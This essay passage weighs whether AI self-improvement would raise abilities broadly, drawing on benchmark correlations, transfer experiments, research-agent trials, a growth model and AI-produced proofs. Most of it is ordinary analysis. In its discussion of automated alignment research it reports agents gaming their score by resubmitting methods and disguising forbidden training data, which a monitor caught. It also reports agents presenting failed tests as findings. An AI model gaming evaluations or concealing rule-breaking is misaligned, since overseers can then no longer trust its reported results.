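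The correction is smaller in real scores. Krakauer fitted a straight line over time to each of his five benchmarks and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the differences in score, so a correlation of around 0.8 with date is realistic. But the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71 after the correction, and the first component's share fell only from 90 to 77 percent. Krakauer gives the average before the correction as 0.82, which matches his wider set of eight benchmarks. By the formula for the first component, a share of 90 percent on five benchmarks implies about 0.87, so the real drop was probably somewhat larger than he reports. The correlation stays high after the correction because it was so high before. If date explains 60 percent of the differences in score on each test, a raw correlation of 0.87 becomes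 (0.87 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.68, while 0.73 becomes only about 0.33.

Zhu made the same correction with more data. He measured a slightly different quantity, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and the correction lowered it from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. He had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and because the drop was 14.9, he reported that the prediction had failed. According to Zhu, Kearns had earlier applied a similar correction to open models, using a curve that predicts performance from a model's scale instead of its date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So age and scale explain a good part of why abilities are correlated, but models of the same age that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others.

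Whether to remove the effect of release date depends on the question. The second premise predicts that abilities will rise together over successive generations of machines, and Zhu points out that the part of the scores that follows the calendar contains real progress. But several things changed between releases. Newer models have more computing power and better training methods, which may well improve many abilities at once. Their developers have also paid for separate training material in law, medicine, coding and other fields. The common rise supports the premise if it comes from the shared improvements, but if it comes from many separate efforts in the same years, it shows only that companies had the money and the reasons to work on everything.

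### Abilities that the tests leave out

Test scores can reveal only differences that the tests measure, so two models that differ only in an untested ability look identical. An ability at which all the models are equally bad also goes undetected, even if it is tested. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) states formally that the number of dimensions that stand out from noise is a lower bound on the number of abilities the models have. The number of factors found also depends on the method of counting. Zhu mentions one analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight, but the second used a more generous rule for what counts as a factor.

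Most items on Chalmers's list are absent from these tables. There are many tests for answering science questions, but hardly any for philosophical reasoning, and none for being happy or bringing about peace. Many of the tests also consist of tasks whose results can be checked, which companies can use for training as easily as for measurement. A strong general factor among these tasks might not extend to other abilities.

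Abilities also group together somewhat differently in models than in people. An average person solves about 60 percent of the abstract visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-2, but people with or working towards a PhD in another field get only 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many language models have been strong on the science questions and weak on the puzzles. When researchers added human test-takers to the Epoch index in 2026, a single ability score could not fit both patterns, so they used four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, carrying out long tasks, and older question-answering tests. Four scores predicted hidden test results much better than one. But only 6 percent of their table of results was filled, and repeated runs settled on the same four dimensions only after the researchers assumed that experts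 are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones.

On this four-part index, the best models of August 2026 were above every group of people in scientific knowledge but below human experts on puzzles. They were forecast to catch up with the experts in spring 2027. Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles suggest that the experts' lead was already small. On the oldest set, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 percent in July, compared with 98 percent for science and engineering graduates. So a gap between abilities can close, but the scores don't show whether this one narrowed because of general progress or because companies worked on puzzles.

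### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem to have little in common. Developers can raise only this ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

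Suppose one company finds a better training method, and its next model gains 5 points on law, coding and chemistry. Another company has a separate team for each subject, and each team raises its subject's score by 5 points. The scores are perfectly correlated in both cases, so factor analysis, which works from those correlations, can't tell the companies apart.

If the second company closes its chemistry team, its AI stops improving at chemistry but keeps improving at law and coding. If the first company closes its chemistry team, its AI keeps improving at chemistry too. This difference matters for an intelligence explosion because a company, or a set of machines, that is trying to build better AI as fast as possible has good reason to put most of its effort into AI research. The other abilities would improve anyway in a deep world, but in a contingent world they would improve only if someone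 decided to work on them or if AI research turned out to need them.

Large gains in H are therefore still possible in the contingent world, but they would come through H′, the capacity to build H. Machines that are very good at AI research might build a much better AI chemist, if someone chose to have them do so. Epoch likewise sees no limit in principle to creating training material specific to every subject. It expects abilities to keep improving broadly as long as growth and investment let developers pay for each improvement.

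Training has sometimes produced narrow abilities and sometimes broad ones. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outdid specialised programs at one language task after another. In what Epoch calls the contingent world, models improve at many things because developers train for each of them. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for this, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, although they might do this even if training carried over well. Epoch suggests trying an unusual test that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tests are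 unusual.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can train one model further on a single subject and measure how its other abilities change. Unlike a table of scores, this experiment keeps everything else the same, including the date. In a deep world, the other scores should rise too.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with mathematics. They first compared more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics and found that most of them had not improved to a similar extent elsewhere. Then they trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitation, adjusting itself to reproduce the worked solutions of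 a larger model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
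| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved on every other score, as we would expect in the deep world. The copy trained by imitation improved at science and planning, but its other six scores fell, some of them severely. So the training method matters at least as much as the subject, and similar gains in one ability can come with gains or losses in others. Some of the largest changes probably reflect the format of the answers rather than ability. A score of 2 percent suggests that the model no longer answers in the form the test requires, and planning may have jumped from 10.7 percent partly because the model started using the required form.

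Mathematics may also be a special case. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on one of six subjects at a time, with 3,000 problems for each, and tested them on all six. Training on any of the subjects improved results in mathematics, coding and science. Results on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) improved much only when the model trained on them directly.

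Cheng and colleagues think the reason is the models' initial training text, which contained a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three subjects. Later training on almost anything helps the models use the mathematics, code and science they had already learned. If this is right, part of the apparent transfer between abilities is better use of earlier learning. The gains on difficult tests fit this explanation. Training on other subjects helped with easy mathematics and coding problems, much less with hard ones, and hardly at all with the hardest tests. In a further experiment, training on harder mathematics problems raised the mathematics scores by up to 6 points but lowered the score on a test of simple coding by 9.

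Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, repeated the comparison with a newer but smaller model of 4 billion parameters and four subjects. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points:

| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
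| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics again improves no matter what the model trains on, and training on logic helps it almost as much as training on mathematics does. Logic and puzzles each improve a lot only when the model trains on that subject. Like Cheng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the initial training containing little of either.

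The science column deserves some suspicion. The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing should give 25 percent. The model started at about 10 percent because it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6 percent, still below guessing, and much of that gain could come from learning to finish with a clear answer. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this problem by training each model until its scores stopped rising and checking that a larger model, which follows instructions better from the start, showed the same pattern. Their finding that logic and tables need their own training is therefore more reliable than the science result.

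Training a model on one subject can also make it worse at another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38 to 25 percent. When they trained on mathematics first, the final science score was 41 percent, slightly better than with science alone. A model trained on logic and then on science lost 5 points on logic. Training on a mixture of subjects avoided some of these losses, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments a mixture of all six subjects did about as well on each subject as training on that subject alone. This helps companies that want to improve every ability, but it is also what one would expect if they have to include every subject in training.

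Results are bleaker for tasks that require a series of actions. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters in one of four simulated settings: shopping on a website, pushing boxes through a maze, doing household chores and running laboratory experiments. They started from two versions of the model. The model's success rate rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the setting where it trained. In the other settings, it fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose only slightly in the remaining two. For example, after training on household chores, one version's success rate at shopping dropped from 34 to 15 percent.

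The losses were smaller when the training setting was rich in information and required long plans, and realism seemed to matter little. Training on the box-pushing maze preserved the model's skill in the simulated laboratory better than training on household chores did, even though chores resemble laboratory work much more. Adding irrelevant details to the training setting also improved results in other settings, as did having the model reason step by step. So developers can influence how well abilities carry over. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains another 8-billion-parameter model to get better over a sequence of tasks in the same environment, and reports some improvement in two kinds of environment the model had not trained in. Perhaps the ability to learn from earlier attempts carries over better than skill at a specific task such as shopping.

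These experiments fit neither of Epoch's worlds exactly, though for new skills they are closer to the contingent one. They all use small models and a few thousand problems or simulated tasks, while the leading companies train much larger models on many subjects at once. Larger models might transfer more of what they learn to other skills. None of the experiments trained a model on AI research, the usual candidate for G, and measured its other abilities. If that training had similar effects, mathematics and coding would probably benefit, and skills that the original training text hardly covered would improve little or even decline unless the model was trained on those too.

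## The ability to do AI research, and what it can build

The ability to do AI research, the usual candidate for G, consists of several abilities: choosing a question, writing the code, running the experiments and judging what the results mean. Machines are much better at some of these than at others. How much other abilities would grow in an intelligence explosion depends partly on which of these the explosion requires.

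### What machines already do

Anthropic rates AI's role in its own AI research on a six-step scale, from playing no part to working without any human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large chunks under close direction. None of the work reached the top step, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without people.

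The economist Karthik Tadepalli explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) how Anthropic built this index. The company sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. It published the totals but not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's 26 percent is nearly all programming or includes a lot of work choosing research questions.

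Programming is probably the most advanced part of AI's ability to do AI research. Claude writes about 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and the bottleneck is now the people who check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the steps that don't get faster limit the overall speed-up. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole project takes 62.5 percent of its former time, which makes it 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

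So AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster, and Anthropic has said this is true of its own work. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it observed. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which disputes this estimate, it implies that researchers would have to work about forty times as fast to double progress. The post's own guess is about five times, and it puts the equivalent figure in another group's forecasting model at about eight.

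These numbers differ widely, but under Amdahl's law they imply similar shares of time spent on researchers' work. If a fortyfold speed-up of that work only doubles the overall pace, the work must take up about 51 percent of the time. For an eightfold speed-up the share is 57 percent, and for a fivefold one it is 63 percent. A modest disagreement about how much of the time in AI progress is spent waiting for computers is therefore enough to produce the whole dispute.

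There is less evidence on how well AI chooses what to do next. In a comparison reported by gentic.news, Anthropic's best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These results don't show that AI has overtaken people at research judgement, because picking one good step in a session already under way is easier than steering a project for a week.

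### Two research questions, six days each

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested all the parts of AI research together. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

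They gave each question to an agent, a language model that can operate a computer and pursue a task over many steps. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had worked on the same question then graded the paper.

Developers have also tested research agents by submitting machine-written papers to conferences and counting acceptances. This method is easy but unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

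The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

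The agents showed poor judgement. Their first ideas were much like those of the human researchers, but the agents tested theirs on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up. When a test failed, they dropped the idea and presented the failure as a finding. One of the two agents planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

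The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which recommended rejection in all fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again with better data.

AI may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a gap between generator and verifier, and suggest that a reliable AI judge could supply the rewards for training AI to do better research. They also note that both papers were bad, so their evidence can't distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything.

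Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also co-authored the evaluation, and they knew that a machine had written the papers. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways in a further run on one of the questions, so the problems weren't unique to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may well do better.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the work of building leading AI systems is open-ended research. Much of it may instead be "hill-climbing", in which researchers try one change after another and keep whatever raises a known score, and AI agents are already good at this.

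### A model of the loop

Tadepalli asks whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In his model AI improves in two ways. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, written α. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks, written ν. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

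1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c × A^η

As A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero, and each processor does the work of more researchers. The numbers μ and η set how fast these two things happen, and c is a constant. Research then improves the technology:

rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is the amount of research, and δ is another constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. β is positive, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

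An explosion occurs in this model only if two inequalities hold:

- efficiency: λη / β > 1
- capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another. Each left-hand side is a rate of return. When it is above 1, every doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles what that research produces, so the next doubling comes sooner. The idea is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with the advantage that one can try to estimate the numbers.

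Gains in efficiency and gains in capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency grows, AI becomes almost free to run on the tasks it can do, but people must still do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research can reach at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the human researchers could do alone. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law again, and the limit is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 10 when it can do nine tenths. With the value Tadepalli prefers, 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370. These limits are generous, but only greater capability raises them.

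If only capability grows, AI can take on more kinds of task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. A firm would have the same problem if it retrained its staff to do every job but hired no one.

To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by the yearly growth in research effort, 0.86, and gets 1.07, which is barely enough. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that until then only people could do. The capability return is 3.45, counting only the growth that comes from better software.

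All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. In 37 percent only capability was sufficient, in 7 percent only efficiency was, and in the other 7 percent neither was. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published estimates. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency, where those estimates differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

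The measure of capability is the weak point for the question of breadth. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, which puts all of AI research on a single scale of difficulty, much as the Epoch index does for abilities in general. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested don't fit such a scale. They got through days of engineering, then abandoned promising ideas because of tests that an experienced researcher might dismiss in minutes. If judgement lags behind engineering in this way, the human share of the work shrinks more slowly than time horizons suggest, and 3.45 is too high. It would have to be more than three times too high for there to be no explosion, which is possible but unlikely from this error alone.

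Every task in the model is an AI research task, so any explosion in it is an explosion of AI research, and nothing makes the machines better at medicine or diplomacy. Ord makes a related complaint about several recent models of this kind, in which the growing quantity is the computational efficiency of AI. He says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than growth in intelligence. He regards them as a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But a billion more researchers of the same kind would mostly do more of what each can already do.

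### Whether the loop needs broad ability

Whether an intelligence explosion would bring broad gains may depend on whether the loop of AI improving AI needs broad ability. If it does, only broadly able machines can keep it going, so an explosion would bring breadth with it. If narrow ability is enough, an explosion could happen without any other ability growing, though others might still grow.

AI researchers' views differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One interviewee, a startup founder, came closest to the first half of the dilemma. The founder called current models "spiky" because they excel at some things, such as mathematics, and are much weaker at others, such as creative writing. The founder thought uniform ability would make real self-improvement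 more likely, because a model could then improve itself in every way it needed to, whereas a spiky one gets stuck wherever it is weak.

A scientist at a leading AI company thought much less breadth would be enough, because a model that is really good at coding needs only a little more work to become very good at AI research. Another scientist at a leading AI company expected self-improvement to raise capabilities "across the board", but the dilemma leaves that conclusion in doubt.

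Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating ideas is easy. This anticipated what went wrong for Kirgis's agents a year later. The interviews show which arguments researchers make, but not how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample wasn't random.

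The evidence somewhat favours the first half of the dilemma. In Tadepalli's model, the loop cannot explode while people still do a fixed share of the work. Agents still do badly at the work that calls for judgement. So an explosion probably needs machines that can weigh evidence, give up on dead ends, budget their time and explain themselves. These abilities would also be useful to a historian or an engineer if they carry over from AI research, but the experiments on transfer give little reason to assume they will.

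But the loop needs breadth only across AI research, which doesn't include calming a border dispute. It may also need an ability only up to a point. Suppose it requires writing only as clear as that of a good research paper. Once the machines can write that well, better writing adds nothing to their research, and their design ability can grow a hundredfold while their writing stays the same. Chalmers's case in which G and H amplify each other is stronger, because there H has to keep growing for G to grow. Judging research ideas might be an ability of this kind, though writing probably isn't.

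The second half of the dilemma looks more plausible if most AI development is hill-climbing, because machines could then raise one score after another with very little research judgement. But "better AI" would mean AI that gets higher scores, and someone has to choose which scores to raise. Even a narrow loop could produce broadly able systems, but, as in Epoch's contingent world, only if the company chose to aim it at many different abilities.

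### Building an ability that the builder lacks

A machine that lacks an ability might still build a machine that has it, a route Chalmers calls H′. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its "indirect reach", which is what it can do by first building something else. He considers three sorts of superintelligence: a mind like a human one but much faster, a large number of minds working together, and a mind that thinks better. He argues that all three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

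Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, provided that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Indirect reach ignores time and cost, so by this measure people may already be able to achieve whatever a superintelligence could. Having that reach therefore doesn't mean that a patient who needs a treatment this year will get it.

Still, when success is easy to recognise, builders can produce abilities far beyond their own. The programmers who made AlphaGo could not have beaten the champions it beat. They didn't need to know how, because a game of Go has a winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from the results.

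The main objection to the indirect route is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, and most of what people care about has no clear measure of success. A training system that can't identify wise advice can't reward it, and may instead reward advice that only sounds wise.

Language models picked up many skills from ordinary text without anyone scoring those skills, so developers can build some abilities without measuring them. But the models learned these skills from examples that people wrote, which doesn't ensure that they can do much better than the examples. The objection that developers must be able to measure an ability to build it is therefore easy to overstate, but it still mostly holds for abilities far beyond the human level, which an intelligence explosion is supposed to bring.

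The consequences may also be worse than a lack of progress. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI systems research how to make their successors safe. They argue that this research includes important "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, and that both people and machines can miss errors on these tasks even if no machine is trying to deceive anyone. People may then believe the research has succeeded when it has failed. Someone who trains an AI to be a good philosopher or a fair judge could make the same mistake.

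### Ten faults with a score attached

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the best evidence so far of automated researchers building something into other systems on request. They chose ten faults of language models that already had public tests, including deception, inventing facts, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. People want honesty and discretion from AI, so each repair is a small case of H′.

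For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. After receiving a score, it shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The agents knew the names of the tests but never saw the questions. They were also not allowed to train the small model to copy their own answers or those of any larger model, so any gain had to come from the training method.

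The score for each test was the share of the remaining distance to perfection that the method covered:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has covered half the distance to 100, so its score is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests of the same fault. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on some tests and neglecting another. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

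The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also improved results on a further test that the agents did not know about, and continued to work on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better in almost every comparison, but they still had faults. On sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap in the comparisons that Chen and colleagues report.

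They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method for one of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven because people got one attempt and saw no results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. On three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the damage check with a score above zero. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

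Compared with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed, these results clearly show the value of a score. Both research groups used Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that had tests to improve on produced methods that also worked on new tests and larger models, while agents without them ran out of good ideas within hours and defended bad ones for days. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the length of each trial and the number of agents, but the score is the obvious difference.

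The design of the score also matters. The agents' gains carried over to other tests of the same fault when the agents were scored on several different tests, but not when they were scored on only one. A few imperfect measures of an ability may therefore be enough if their flaws differ. Some agents also tried to get around the rules. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, and occasionally because it had tried to disguise forbidden training data.

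In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before Opus received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised Opus's safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a system can improve a somewhat stronger one, as a chain of successors would require. It is less clear whether a system can give another a virtue it lacks itself. Chen and colleagues did not set out to test that, and the agents may have been more honest than the models they trained.

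Each of these repairs depended on people having already named the fault and written tests for it. Chen and colleagues say that agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or rare and no test exists. They also expect trouble with faults that appear only after days of work. Half-hour trials allow hundreds of attempts but week-long trials allow very few, so progress on such faults could fall behind progress on abilities that are quick to check. The same would hold for any ability whose results take years to appear. The experiment gives good reason to expect fast progress where there are several decent tests and quick feedback, but very little reason to expect it elsewhere.

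A high score isn't enough if nobody chooses to use the AI for that kind of work. Computing power used to build a better AI doctor can't also be used to build a better AI researcher. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned a similar trade-off between using limited computing power for a company's own research and selling it to customers. Safety work also competes for computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, it received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to Raj, although the company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

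On the other hand, a company that pursued only AI research would give up a great deal of money. One scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that the companies have vast incentives to trade with the rest of the world, because they know much less about every other field than about AI. If so, people in those fields would have to supply much of what the indirect route needs, starting with a way to tell good work from bad.

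## Science

Chalmers found a link to G more plausible for science than for happiness. But scientific fields differ in how they find out whether a result is right. A computer can check even an enormous formal proof within a day, while a cancer researcher may wait years to learn whether a treatment helps patients live longer. If automated researchers need good tests and quick feedback, mathematics should gain the most from better AI, and laboratory science more slowly.

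### Open problems in mathematics

For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to read it. Now an author can write out every step in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Apart from bugs in the software, which should very rarely matter, a proof that passes is correct. But the kernel can't check whether the statement in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, so people still have to do that.

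Epoch AI used Lean to build a test from unsolved math problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he considered both difficult and important from the 652 still open. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

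Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. The number of solved problems rose from two to five, while the total cost rose from about $20,000 for the original run to over $220,000 across all attempts. Luck played some part, since Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three. It made between two and five attempts at most of the remaining 63 problems and solved none of them.

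By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This doesn't mean AI became several times better at mathematics in two months. OpenAI used a different model and didn't have to keep to Epoch's budget or write every proof in Lean, which can be a huge job. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in May, the proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

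On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more manuscripts. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores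 y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That list would be very useful for judging how broad the model's ability is, because only the failures could show whether there are kinds of mathematics at which it always fails.

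In November came a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and these points in turn describe how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it a day later, after four checks:

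- Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Alpöge contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. He brought his own expertise to repeated attempts with Claude, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without an expert's help.

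### Which theorem, and who understands it

People can disagree about what an AI has proved even when its Lean proof is correct. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

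A deeper dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the official statement of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory. A proof checker cannot settle this, because Woit's complaint is that OpenAI proved a different theorem from the one people were waiting for.

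Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and progress on this is much slower. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the October release that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs yet. One of them, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, made the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work easier. But according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), Kim told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and it was still unverified in late November. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result don't claim to understand it fully either.

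The Riemann proof has no readable version. Reports of a 250,000-page version came from a joke by Alpöge, as he explained in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

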